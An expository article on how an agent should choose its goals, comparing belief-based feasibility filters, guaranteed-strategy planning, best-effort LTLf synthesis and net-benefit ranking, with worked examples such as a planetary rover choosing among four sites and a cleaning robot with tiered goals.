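# How an Agent Should Choose Its Goals: Feasibility, Uncertainty and Cheaper Alternatives

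## Why a desirable state can be a poor goal

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program that books flights. Agents generally prefer some states of the world to others, and many adopt goals, which are particular states they try to bring about. *What is an intelligent system?* (Molina, 2026) distinguishes adopting goals from choosing the actions to reach them. Research on automated planning has mostly dealt with choosing actions. In the classical planning problem, as *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes it, the agent starts with an initial state, a goal and a model of its actions, and has to find a plan that leads from the initial state to the goal. It cannot change the goal. Aha works on agents that can, and notes that they are useful only in environments too complex for a designer to list in advance the right goal for every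 situation.

In those environments, the state an agent would like best is often the wrong goal. The agent may be unable to reach it, may need luck to reach it, or may have to spend so much effort that a slightly worse state would be a better goal.

### Wanting a state and adopting it

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes wishing from choosing. He observes that it makes sense for people to wish for something impossible, such as immortality, or something outside their control, such as a certain athlete's victory, but that they choose only what they think their own efforts could bring about. This fits modern usage only loosely, since Aristotle says we wish for goals and choose the means to them. For example, we wish to be healthy, and choose the actions that will make us so.

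*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014), a paper on how a robot might develop goals without a teacher, builds a similar restriction into its definition of a goal, which is a set of world states that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve "as a result of its own action". A goal is a set of states because it leaves most of the world unspecified. A robot arm reaching for a cup succeeds when its hand is at the cup, whatever the temperature of the room, so all states with the hand there count as equivalent.

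The definition excludes several things that resemble goals. A wish for a sunny day is not a goal because nothing the agent does would produce one. "Get more reward" is not a goal either, because it doesn't specify a level at which the agent would have succeeded. Affordances, the psychologists' term for what an object lets an agent do with it (a flat surface affords standing on), are also excluded because the agent could act on them but need not want to. Molina is less strict about improvement and counts preferences to optimise, such as a short travel time, as a kind of goal, while granting that they never define a point at which the agent has finished.

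Rolf and Asada also pair every goal with a way of detecting the result of the agent's action. An agent whose goal is to have a sandwich must be able to tell whether it has one.

From here on, a desirable state is any state the agent would prefer to be in, whether or not it can get there. A goal is a state, or a set of states, that the agent has set out to bring about by its own action. Commitment is the disposition to keep pursuing a goal without reconsidering it at every step. The definition of a goal rules out a sunny day, which the agent can't bring about, but it doesn't settle which states the agent should adopt as goals. It still allows a venture that is as likely to fail as to succeed, or one that would exhaust the agent's resources.

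### States, actions and policies

*Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter in a standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, introduces the vocabulary of planning with the example of a driver in Romania. A state describes how things stand, including only what matters for the task. Here it is the town the driver is in, and it leaves out the scenery and the radio programme. An action takes the driver from one town to a neighbouring one, and a transition model gives the state that results from each action in each state. Each action has a cost, here measured in kilometres, and the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its legs. Planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state, preferably the one with the lowest total cost.

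In the simplest version of planning, actions are deterministic, meaning that each has exactly one outcome. A driver who sets out for Sibiu arrives there, so the plan can be a fixed list of moves. Real actions are often nondeterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state can have different outcomes, because a wheel slips or snow blocks a road. The agent may know how probable each outcome is, or only which outcomes are possible. In both cases a fixed list may fail, since the driver could end up in Zerind by accident and would need to know what to do there. The agent then needs a policy, or strategy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation it may meet. It also has to watch for dead ends, which are states from which it can no longer reach the goal.

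A state is feasible if the agent can achieve it from where it is. When actions are nondeterministic, "can achieve" may mean that the agent believes success is possible, that some policy guarantees success, or that success has a certain probability. Much of the disagreement about goals is over which of these an agent should require.

### A rover with four sites

Suppose a planetary rover can make one trip, to one of four sites. The value of a site is how much the rover would gain by reaching it. Each attempt uses energy and time, measured in the same units as value, and the rover loses them even if the attempt fails.

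| Site | Value | Cost of attempt | Chance of success | Chance × value | Chance × value − cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Crater | 90 | 20 | 0.5 | 45 | 25 |
| Outcrop | 80 | 60 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Gravel bed | 75 | 15 | 1 | 75 | 60 |

The last column shows each goal's net benefit, which is the expected value of pursuing it minus the expected cost. The rover has a 50% chance of reaching the crater. If it gets there, it comes out 70 ahead (90 minus 20), and if it fails, it loses 20, so the net benefit is 25 on average. The gravel bed is the best goal by a wide margin, even though it is the least desirable of the four sites. The ridge is the most desirable site but the worst goal, because driving towards it uses 30 units and gains nothing.

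The ridge is infeasible, the crater is uncertain and the outcrop is too costly. Each fault alone explains why its site loses to the gravel bed. If the rover were sure of reaching them, the ridge and the crater would each score 70 and beat the gravel bed. The outcrop would also beat it, with a score of 65, if it cost no more than the gravel bed does. The crater would win with any chance of success above eight in nine, or about 0.89, and the outcrop would win at any cost below 20, which is a third of its actual cost.

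People face the crater's problem in their careers. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* (2020), a study of how people divide their efforts between goals, describes someone who has worked towards a dream job for some time and now sees that they probably won't get it, but could secure a less attractive one. If they hold out, they risk losing both. In the Rubicon model, which psychologists use to describe such choices, people first compare their possible goals and only later act on one. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (2017) summarises this comparison as depending on how likely a person is to attain each goal and how much they value it. If the rover considered only those two quantities, the outcrop would rank first, by 80 to 75, but including cost reverses the order.

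The flaw in aiming for certainty is easy to miss because certainty looks safe. *Agent Design Space* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) describes a hypothetical tutoring program that tries to maximise the probability that a student knows a concept. The program would keep teaching and testing the same material as long as there was a slight chance that the student's mistakes came from misunderstanding rather than tiredness or boredom, which the student would find very annoying.

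### What the sum assumes

The arithmetic takes five things for granted, and relaxing any of them can change the ranking.

This calculation assumes the rover knows its chances. If the rover wrongly put its chance of reaching the crater at 0.9, it would score the crater at 61 and go there instead of to the gravel bed. Because the true chance is 0.5, it would get 35 fewer units on average than if it had gone to the gravel bed.

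The sum also doesn't account for risk. It gives an even chance of gaining 70 or losing 20 the same value as a certain gain of 25. A rover with so little charge that losing 20 would disable it has good reason to rank the gamble lower.

Failure usually has consequences beyond the cost of the attempt, but the table counts them as zero. *Planning with Uncertainty* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) points out that when an agent can't be sure of reaching its goal, there may be many different ways to fall short, and one failure can do far more harm than another. If a failed descent into the crater damages the rover, a harm of 100, the crater scores 45 − 50 − 20 = −25, which is hardly better than the ridge. A failed attempt could instead produce useful photographs, in which case the crater should score more than 25.

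Rolf and Asada argue for something like the restriction to a single goal. In their view, any one system inside an agent can have only one active goal at a time, although different systems, such as those working on different timescales, may each have their own. An agent can still pursue several goals in sequence. A rover with enough charge for two trips could visit the gravel bed and then try the crater, for a total of 85, provided the crater is no harder to reach from there. Aha mentions oversubscription planning, a branch of planning in which the planner has to decide which of several conflicting goals to attempt.

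The assumption that complicates matters most is that someone has already chosen a policy for each site. The crater's 0.5 chance of success and cost of 20 apply to only one way of getting into it, say straight down the near wall. If a longer route had a cost of 45 and always worked, the crater would be worth 45 instead of 25. The gravel bed would still score higher, but the example shows that nobody can score a goal properly without first doing some of the planning that the goal was supposed to direct.

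### Why have goals at all

If the rover has to estimate chances, values and costs anyway, it is fair to ask what the goal contributes. The rover could compare every policy open to it by expected value, follow the best one, and never adopt a goal. Poole and Mackworth come close to recommending this. They call the simple notion of a goal inadequate under uncertainty, because whoever designs an agent has to trade good outcomes off against bad ones, and a goal only divides outcomes into successes and failures. Maximising the probability of success does not repair it. An agent whose goal was to minimise its probability of injury in a car accident would never get into a car, walk down a sidewalk or even go to the ground floor of a building. (One answer, the view that ranks goals by net benefit, is to treat goals as a kind of preference.)

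The argument for having goals is that thinking takes time and computation. The number of possible sequences of actions grows exponentially with their length. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), a study of how people prune such sequences, illustrates this with chess. A player has thirty-odd moves available, and the opponent has about as many replies. At thirty each, looking one move ahead for both sides means considering 900 sequences, two moves means 810,000, and three means 729 million. The paper adds that planning a route or preparing a meal presents the same difficulty. The situation can also change while the agent is thinking, so, as Poole and Mackworth remark in *Agent Design Space*, it may not be much use to spend ten minutes working out what would have been best ten minutes ago.

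A goal reduces the number of options an agent has to consider. Russell and Norvig's driver starts as a tourist in Arad who wants to improve his suntan and his Romanian, see the sights, enjoy the nightlife and avoid hangovers. Weighing all these desires against each other for every possible day would be complicated. But the tourist also has a nonrefundable ticket for a flight out of Bucharest the next day, so it makes sense to adopt the goal of being there in time. He can then reject any course of action that doesn't meet this goal without considering it further. He can also use the goal to make other decisions, such as when to leave Arad and where to stop for lunch. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) made this a principle for designing agents with limited time to think. They argued that a major role of an agent's plans is to limit how much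 further reasoning it has to do. This limit also matters when the agent must decide whether to give up a goal.

The tourist's goal works well because it was based on the tourist's wider preferences and a fixed fact about the ticket. But a bad goal narrows the search just as much. A rover that has adopted reaching the ridge as its goal will reject every route that does not lead there, including the short drive to the gravel bed.

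The main views of how an agent should choose its goals differ over what it should require of a state before adopting it:

- An agent should adopt only goals that it believes it can achieve, which rules out the ridge but not the crater.
- An agent should adopt a goal only if it has a strategy that is certain to reach it, which leaves the outcrop and the gravel bed.
- An agent should weigh the probability of success against cost, and may accept a somewhat lower chance where the saving is large enough.
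- An agent should rank its possible goals by net benefit, as in the last column of the rover's table.
- A goal is a target for the agent to aim at, and scoring it as one outcome among others mistakes what it is for.

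## The view that agents should adopt only goals they believe achievable

The least demanding of these views is that an agent should adopt a goal only if its beliefs don't rule out achieving it. An agent may still want a state it believes it can't reach, but it shouldn't adopt that state as a goal, because its effort would be wasted. "Feasible" here means believed possible, and the agent may be mistaken. The view comes from philosophical work on intention, which AI researchers later turned into formal logics.

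### Intentions as parts of a plan

In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), the philosopher Michael Bratman starts from the observation that people are planning creatures. They settle in advance what they will do later, sometimes by picking one of several equally attractive options, and then arrange their other activities around that choice. Intentions are typically parts of such plans. Planning helps with almost any purpose because it lets people coordinate their own activities over time and with each other.

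An intention can only do this if it fits with the rest of the agent's plan and with the agent's beliefs. Bratman calls a person's intentions weakly consistent if they could all be carried out together, and strongly consistent if they could all be carried out together while everything the person believes is true. Suppose someone intends to take the noon train and be at the office by one, but believes the journey takes two hours. These intentions are weakly consistent, because a faster train could satisfy both, but not strongly consistent. Bratman holds that rational intentions should be strongly consistent, other things being equal.

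Desires don't have to meet this standard. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

Requiring consistency also saves an agent work, because the agent can reject an option that conflicts with its existing intentions without first weighing that option's merits. This is one way plans limit further reasoning, the role that Bratman, Israel and Pollack gave them. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) presents a logic that captures the roles Bratman gave to intentions, including this one, known as a "screen of admissibility". Its example is a cook who intends to hard-boil their only egg and can't get another in time. The cook shouldn't also intend to make an omelette, and can rule it out without working out which dish would be nicer.

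### Cohen and Levesque's logic

In this logic, a possible world is a complete sequence of events, past and future. At any moment the agent has a set B of belief worlds, which are compatible with everything it believes, and a set C of chosen worlds, which it has opted for. It believes a statement if the statement is true in all its belief worlds, and chooses a statement if it is true in all its chosen worlds. A constraint called realism requires every chosen world to be a belief world (C ⊆ B).

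This constraint is enough to exclude goals the agent believes impossible. If an agent believes it will never reach a certain summit, it doesn't reach the summit in any of its belief worlds. Its chosen worlds are all belief worlds, so it doesn't reach the summit in those either. Since the logic requires at least one chosen world, the agent can't have chosen to reach the summit.

The central definition is of a persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate it, writing CHOOSE for what the original calls GOAL. In slightly condensed form, for an agent x and a statement φ:

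LATER φ ≡ ¬φ ∧ ◇φ

A-GOAL(x, φ) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER φ) ∧ BEL(x, ¬φ)

P-GOAL(x, φ) ≡ A-GOAL(x, φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, φ) ∨ BEL(x, □¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER φ))

The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always", so □¬φ means that φ will never be true. BEFORE(p, q) means that if q ever comes true, p comes true first. The first line defines "later" as "not now but eventually". The second defines an achievement goal, which is something the agent believes isn't true yet and has chosen to be true later. A persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent won't drop until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

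Munindar Singh identified a gap in the definition in 1992. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. Suppose an agent has φ as a persistent goal, never comes to believe φ is impossible, and is always right when it believes φ is true. It must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only if it believes φ is true. Since that belief is correct, φ must come true, even if φ was improbable and the agent did nothing to bring it about. Creel and colleagues fix this by adding an assumption that rules out endless procrastination. The agent must at some point form a plan that it thinks will work and act on it, unless it first concludes that φ is impossible.

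Singh's criticism shows how little the realism constraint requires of a goal. A sunny day tomorrow satisfies the constraint, since most people believe it might happen. To rule it out, a definition must also require that the agent bring the state about by its own action. Cohen and Levesque include that condition in their definition of an intention, but not in their definition of a persistent goal.

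### Two tests that can disagree

"Believes it achievable" can mean two things. An agent might only have to lack the belief that the goal is impossible, which is all that Cohen and Levesque's realism requires. Or it might have to believe positively that it can achieve the goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, impose the second requirement, which they call strong realism. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.)

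Their worlds are trees instead of lines, each with one past and many possible futures, and the branches represent the agent's options. An agent that is unsure of the facts has several belief trees, one for each way things might be. Every belief tree must contain a goal tree, which is roughly the same tree with the unwanted branches removed. An agent has a goal only if it holds in all the goal trees. So if the agent has the goal of being able to reach some state, every goal tree has a branch leading there. Every belief tree must then have one too, which means the agent believes it can reach that state.

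A hiker wants to reach a hut on the far side of a river. The only way across is a bridge, and she doesn't know whether last night's flood destroyed it. She doesn't believe that reaching the hut is impossible, because in some of her belief worlds the bridge is standing and she arrives. Cohen and Levesque's test therefore lets her adopt reaching the hut as a goal. But in the tree where the bridge is gone, no branch leads to the hut, so she doesn't believe that she can reach it, and strong realism rules out the goal. She could still adopt the goal of finding out whether the bridge is standing, which she can do in either case.

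The strong realism test depends on how the modeller represents uncertainty and not on how much of it there is, so it is not a demand for safety. Suppose the hiker knows that the bridge is standing but icy, so she may slip and have to turn back. Rao and Georgeff allow a tree to contain separate branches for the success and failure of an attempt, and one branch that reaches the hut is enough. The goal of reaching the hut would then pass, even if her chance of getting there were the same as when she was unsure about the flood. But Rao and Georgeff also compare different belief worlds to the outcomes of a chance event in a decision tree. If a modeller followed that comparison and gave the slip its own tree, the goal would fail.

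### Alice's Saturday

Neither logic specifies what an agent should do when its first choice fails the test. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, answer this by starting from an ordered list of acceptable outcomes. Their example is Alice, who is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit John, next best would be to visit her parents, who live near him, and failing both she would settle for watching a film at home. They write this as a rule:

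saturday ⇒ visit_John ⊙ visit_parents ⊙ watch_movie

The symbol ⊙ means "or, if that is not possible". A second rule, which describes the world, is that Alice can't visit John if he is away. The logic then derives Alice's desires, goal and intention from the one list. Each of the three outcomes is a desire unless a stronger rule opposes it. The paper calls the most preferred outcome her goal, even if she believes she can't achieve it. Her intention is the first outcome that doesn't conflict with her beliefs, and this corresponds to an adopted goal in the sense used so far.

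Suppose Alice learns that John is away for the weekend. By the second rule, she then believes that she can't visit him, which rules out the first item on her list. Nothing in her beliefs rules out the second, so she intends to visit her parents. If she also believed that she couldn't visit them, she would intend to watch the film. Her preferences haven't changed, and if John came home early, she would intend to visit him based on the same list.

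Norms can remove items in the same way. In another version, John is at home but serving a sentence of home confinement, and the law forbids visits for the first two months. Alice believes she could visit him, so visiting him is still her intention. But her social intention, which Governatori and colleagues define as one that breaks no rules, is again to visit her parents.

Alice moves down the list only when she believes an outcome is unavailable. If she has no idea whether John is at home, she intends to visit him. The logic therefore uses the weaker of the two tests, which requires only that the agent not believe her preferred outcome is unavailable.

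The method is also fast. Governatori and colleagues prove that an algorithm can derive every attitude in time proportional to the size of the agent's theory, which is the number of rules plus the number of times a basic statement or its negation occurs. The version where John is away has a size of ten: two facts, six occurrences within the rules, and the two rules themselves. Most rival frameworks, they say, typically need exponential time.

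### Why belief has to stand in for proof

The algorithm is fast partly because it starts from rules that specify what makes an outcome unavailable, so it doesn't have to search for a way to visit John. A more cautious agent might want to prove that a plan exists before adopting a goal, but in general this is too much work, even if actions are deterministic.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete for planning problems that describe each state by a list of facts that are either true or false. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

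A problem that is short to describe can require a very long plan. In one puzzle, 30 switches in a row are all off, and the goal is to have them all on. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. The only way to reach the goal is to count up in binary, which takes 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 moves, or about 34 years at one move a second. A person can spot the pattern in this puzzle, but a planner can't rely on finding such a pattern.

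Bylander's result concerns the worst case, but plenty of practical problems are easy. The driver in Romania can check almost instantly that there is a road to Bucharest, because the map lists every town. Without such a map, an agent has to rely on experience, general rules and whatever searching it has time for.

An agent that adopts only goals it believes achievable will sometimes misjudge what it can achieve. If it wrongly believes that a goal is impossible, it won't try, so it may never discover the mistake. The rule therefore tends to preserve the agent's false beliefs about what it can't do. It is less likely to preserve the opposite mistake, because an agent that attempts an impossible goal will fail and perhaps learn something.

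### Intending what one believes impossible

Some philosophers deny that belief limits intention in this way. *Trying the Impossible* (Ludwig, 1995) defends the "autonomy thesis", which holds that a person can intend to do something while believing it to be impossible. Fred Adams had objected that the thesis can't explain why an action counts as an attempt at one thing and not another. If people could try to do what they believe impossible, Ludwig could apparently try to fly across the Atlantic by typing the abstract of his paper. Adams avoids this absurdity by holding that nobody can try to do what they believe they can't.

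One can accept that typing isn't an attempt to fly without going as far as Adams. Suppose a driver is convinced that the car's battery is dead, but turns the key because a passenger insists. Turning the key is how people start cars, so it makes sense to describe this as trying to start the car, whatever the driver expects. Nobody crosses an ocean by typing, so the same reasoning doesn't make typing an attempt to fly. Whether something is an attempt could depend on the kind of action it is, and not on the agent's confidence that it will work.

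Even if Ludwig is right, the filter can still hold as a rule about what agents should do. Bratman accepts that someone might intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home while believing that they won't. The demand for consistency implies only that this person is, other things being equal, open to criticism for it.

The driver is harder to criticise, because turning the key takes a second and people are sometimes wrong about batteries. A defender of the filter could reply that the driver thinks starting the car is very unlikely, not impossible. This reply weakens the filter, because agents are rarely certain that something can't happen, and a filter that rejects only those goals rejects very little. If the filter also rejects very unlikely goals, it rules out long shots that take almost no effort to try. A yes-or-no test has no good place to draw the line, because whether a long shot is worth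 trying depends on how much effort it takes and what the agent could gain.

### Two targets, one prize

A different problem arises when goals are achievable separately but not together. In an example from Bratman, a skilled, ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. Both targets are difficult, and there is a reward for hitting either. The player knows that the games are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so nobody can hit both. Bratman thinks it perfectly reasonable to shoot at both anyway, because the better chance of hitting one of them outweighs the risk of a shutdown.

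Whether this is true depends on how accurate the shots are. Suppose each shot has a probability p of being on target, independently of the other, and that two accurate shots shut down the machines. Shooting at one target wins with probability p. Shooting at both wins when exactly one shot is accurate, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.3 the chances are 0.3 and 0.42, so it is better to shoot at both. With p = 0.9 they are 0.9 and 0.18, so it is better to shoot at one, because two shots would probably both be accurate and shut down the machines. The chances are equal at p = 0.5.

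If the player intends to hit each target, the two intentions aren't strongly consistent, so a sensible strategy is irrational by Bratman's own standard. Bratman answers that the player intends to hit neither target and only tries to hit each. But a player who hits the first target by skill, in the way they were trying to, has hit it intentionally. Bratman therefore concludes that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do that very thing.

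Many philosophers find this answer strained. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, gives their reasons, including that trying to do something implies intending to do it, and that having something as a goal is the same as intending it. Some have concluded that rationality doesn't require consistent intentions at all. Núñez offers them a narrower rule, under which an agent that intends one end shouldn't intend another if it believes that intending the second would itself prevent it from achieving the first. The player can satisfy this rule, because neither shot is reliable enough for merely aiming at the second target to rule out hitting the first. If the player were sure of hitting whatever they aimed at, intending to hit both would be self-defeating. This fits the arithmetic, since the second shot helps only if the player is more likely to miss than to hit.

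For the design of agents, the two positions differ less than they seem to. The player has adopted two goals, and each passes the filter by itself, but the player can't sensibly plan on achieving both, for example by spending two rewards in advance. An agent can use Núñez's rule to decide what to attempt, and apply Bratman's stricter demand to anything that its other plans depend on.

### Whether the agent must expect to succeed

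Other philosophers think that this filter is too weak, and that an agent who intends to do something must believe that it will do it. In *Intention as Belief*, Schwenkler summarises an argument, made with Berislav Marušić, that an intention simply is a belief about what one will do, reached by reasoning about what to do. Part of the evidence is how people plan. Someone who intends to speak at a conference in February books a hotel in the host city, which would make little sense unless they believed they would be there.

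This view seems to rule out intending anything uncertain. Schwenkler and Marušić reply that intentions often have unstated conditions. On their account, someone who intends to give a talk believes they will give it if the airlines are running and none of their children is ill. An agent could likewise intend to achieve an uncertain goal if certain things go well. But that intention doesn't help the agent decide whether to start when it doesn't know if those things will go well.

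Bratman's absent-minded cyclist is a counterexample to the stronger requirement. The cyclist plans to stop at the bookstore but, knowing how easily they forget things while riding, doesn't believe they will stop. Bratman also argues against a compromise in which the agent must believe success is more likely than not. If two goals each have a 60% chance of success, and the chances are independent, the chance of achieving both is 36%. An agent could then rationally intend each goal but not the pair, which is awkward if the purpose of intentions is to combine into larger plans.

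### What the filter lets through

When the filter's beliefs are accurate, it reliably removes hopeless goals, such as the rover's ridge. It doesn't remove the uncertain crater or the costly outcrop. (A modeller who used strong realism and gave a failed descent its own tree would exclude the crater, but would still admit the outcrop.)

An agent that works like Alice chooses the remaining site it values most. The rover therefore skips the ridge and heads for the crater, the next most valuable site, for an average net benefit of 25. If it learned that the crater was blocked, it would go to the outcrop and gain 20. It would choose the gravel bed, and gain 60, only if it learned that the outcrop was blocked too. The rover does best when it believes it can't reach any of the sites it prefers to the gravel bed.

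A designer could avoid this by putting the gravel bed at the top of the list, but would first have to work out each option's chance of success and the resources it needs, then redo the list whenever these changed. Alice's list doesn't need this revision because her options differ mainly in how much she likes them and whether they are available. The rover's options differ in how likely they are to succeed and how many resources they need, and neither the logic nor the list can record those quantities.

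## The view that a goal should come with a guaranteed strategy

A stricter view is that an agent should adopt a goal only if it has a strategy that achieves the goal whatever happens. "Feasible" here means guaranteed. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, build this rule into a system that manages an agent's goals while it operates. The system adopts a new goal only if the agent can achieve it, along with every more important goal it already holds, no matter how the environment behaves. (Giuseppe De Giacomo, a computer scientist at Oxford and Rome, has co-written much of the work on this view.)

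One attraction of this view is that an agent can rely on its goals when it makes further plans, provided it can guarantee them all together. If each goal is only likely to succeed, the chance that they all succeed can still be low.

The agent's model in this view also lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. Nau (2012), in *Planning Based on Model Checking*, gives two reasons for leaving probabilities out: accurate ones may not be available, and calculating with them may introduce inaccuracies. For example, a designer may know that a robot's gripper sometimes drops its load without knowing how often.

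### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

When actions can have several outcomes, one policy can lead to many different courses of events. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, classify plans by how many of these reach the goal:

- A weak plan may succeed. At least one possible course of events reaches the goal.
- A strong plan always succeeds. Every possible course of events reaches the goal.
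- A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. It may repeat itself, but it never loses the possibility of reaching the goal, and it succeeds if outcomes are fair. Fairness means that the agent doesn't go round in a circle forever when one of its actions could take it out.

In Nau's example, a robot starts at location 1 and has to get to location 4. It can try to drive there directly, but it may fail and stay at location 1. It can also drive to location 2 and then head for location 3, though it may end up at location 5 instead. It can reliably drive to location 4 from either 3 or 5.

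A planner can look for a strong plan by working backwards from the goal. It keeps a list of solved locations, which at first contains only location 4. In each round it adds every location that has an action whose outcomes are all on the list. The first round adds 3 and 5, the second adds 2, and the third adds 1. Location 1 isn't added sooner because the direct drive might leave the robot at 1, which isn't on the list yet. The route through 2 is therefore a strong plan.

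Suppose the robot can't leave location 5, as in another of Nau's examples. The first round adds only location 3. The planner can't add location 2, because the robot might get stuck at 5, and it can't add location 1, because the direct drive might fail. The search ends without reaching the start, so there is no strong plan. The direct drive is still a weak plan, because it might reach location 4 and a weak plan needs only one good outcome.

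It also has a strong cyclic plan, which is to keep trying the direct drive. The route through location 2 doesn't qualify, because a robot stuck at location 5 cannot reach the goal.

Whether a strong cyclic plan counts as a guarantee is debatable. *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) gives the example of hitting a coconut to break it. An agent with a strong plan can reach the goal without visiting any state twice, which limits how long it can take, but there is no limit on how many blows the coconut may need. Even if outcomes are fair, a coconut with a one in a hundred chance of breaking per blow takes a hundred blows on average. If the person isn't strong enough to break it, the model is wrong to list "it breaks" as an outcome, and following the plan means hitting the coconut forever.

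### Stating goals in temporal logic

Reaching a location is a simple goal. Others concern the order of events or everything that happens along the way, such as cleaning the lab before the office, or never letting the battery run out. Researchers often write these in linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is a sequence of states, each of which specifies which basic facts are true at that moment. It is finite because the agent is supposed to complete the goal and stop. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has ◇ ("eventually") and □ ("always"), both of which include the present moment, and two further operators for time:

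- ○φ ("next") means that there is a next moment and φ is true then.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment before that.

The goal of reaching location 4 without ever running out of power is then ◇at_4 ∧ □¬battery_empty.

Researchers define a guarantee for such goals by treating the situation as a game between the agent and its environment, meaning everything the agent doesn't control, including other people. An agent strategy σ gives an action for each sequence of states so far. An environment strategy γ gives an outcome for each sequence of the agent's actions. Together they determine a single trace, Play(σ, γ). σ is winning for a goal φ if, for every γ, Play(σ, γ) is finite and satisfies φ.

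For a goal like reaching location 4, a winning strategy is a strong plan. The environment doesn't have to be hostile. Checking the strategy against every possible γ just ensures that its success never depends on luck.

Finding a winning strategy resembles the backward search from location 4. The software first translates the formula into an automaton, a device with finitely many states that tracks how much of the goal remains. It then combines the automaton with the model of the environment and searches backwards from the states where the goal is complete.

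The automaton can be enormous. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues note that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal, n, so the time needed can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4.3 billion at n = 5. The problem is EXPTIME-complete in the number of basic facts in the environment model, so growth in that number adds only a single exponential.

### Best-effort strategies

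*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) describes a robot building an arch out of blocks in a workspace it shares with a person. After each of the robot's actions, the person can move blocks. The robot has no winning strategy, because the person can always take the arch apart. Software that looks only for winning strategies would produce no plan, even though the person might leave the arch alone or help build it.

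*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) shows how to compute a best-effort strategy for the robot to follow instead. One strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it, so any alternative that succeeds where it fails must also fail somewhere it succeeds.

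There is an equivalent definition in terms of histories, where a history is the course of events so far. For a given strategy, a history has one of these values:

- +1 (winning) if the strategy succeeds from there whatever the environment does;
- −1 (losing) if it fails from there whatever the environment does;
- 0 (pending) if it depends on the environment.

The value of a history h, val(h), is the highest value any strategy can get from it. A strategy is best-effort if it gets val(h) at every history h that can arise while the agent follows it.

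The robot that can't leave location 5 is in a winning situation at location 3, a losing one at 5, and a pending one at 1 and 2. If it tries the direct drive once and then stops, it isn't making its best effort, because it settles for −1 when 0 is available. It is making its best effort if it keeps trying the direct drive, or if it goes through location 2, even though it might get stuck that way, because both strategies get 0 at locations 1 and 2. Neither strategy dominates the other, because the direct drive might fail every time while the route through 2 works, or the reverse. Aminof and colleagues accept that there is no way to rank such strategies without further information about the environment. The definition therefore allows the robot to take a risk that a strong cyclic planner would avoid.

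Every goal has a best-effort strategy. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu prove this by repairing a strategy step by step. They start with any strategy that uses only available actions. If it gets less than val(h) at some history h, they replace everything it does from there on with a strategy that gets val(h). This can only turn losing into pending or winning, or pending into winning, so it doesn't make earlier histories worse. Repeating this wherever the strategy still falls short produces a chain of strategies whose limit gets the best available value everywhere.

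In practice, the software solves one game in which the environment opposes the agent and another in which it helps. The agent follows the first game's solution wherever that guarantees success, follows the second's where success is possible but not guaranteed, and otherwise takes any available action. Aminof and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", showed that the worst-case complexity is the same as for finding a winning strategy. When a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so the agent can look for a best-effort strategy from the start without losing anything. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, compared three ways of implementing the method and found that the best was faster than leading tools that compute only guaranteed strategies.

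### Goals in several tiers

An agent may be able to guarantee a modest goal while a more ambitious one is only possible. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) handles this with a list of goals φ₁, …, φₙ, in which any trace that satisfies one goal also satisfies all the easier ones before it.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. It can move freely between four offices, but the two labs are behind security gates, which the building manager may close at any time. The robot starts in Office A with the gates open. Its goals, from easiest to hardest, are:

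- φ₁ = ◇office_D_clean, to clean Office D;
- φ₂ = ◇office_D_clean ∧ ◇lab_II_clean, to clean Lab II as well;
- φ₃ = ◇(lab_II_clean ∧ ○◇office_D_clean), to clean Lab II first and Office D afterwards.

The robot can guarantee φ₁ by staying out of the labs until it has cleaned Office D. This rules out φ₃ but not φ₂. The paper defines an adaptive strategy as one that guarantees the hardest goal the agent can currently guarantee and, subject to that, leaves open the hardest goal that is still possible. The robot therefore goes through the offices to Office D, cleans it, and checks the gates. If they are open, it can guarantee φ₂, so it goes on to clean Lab II.

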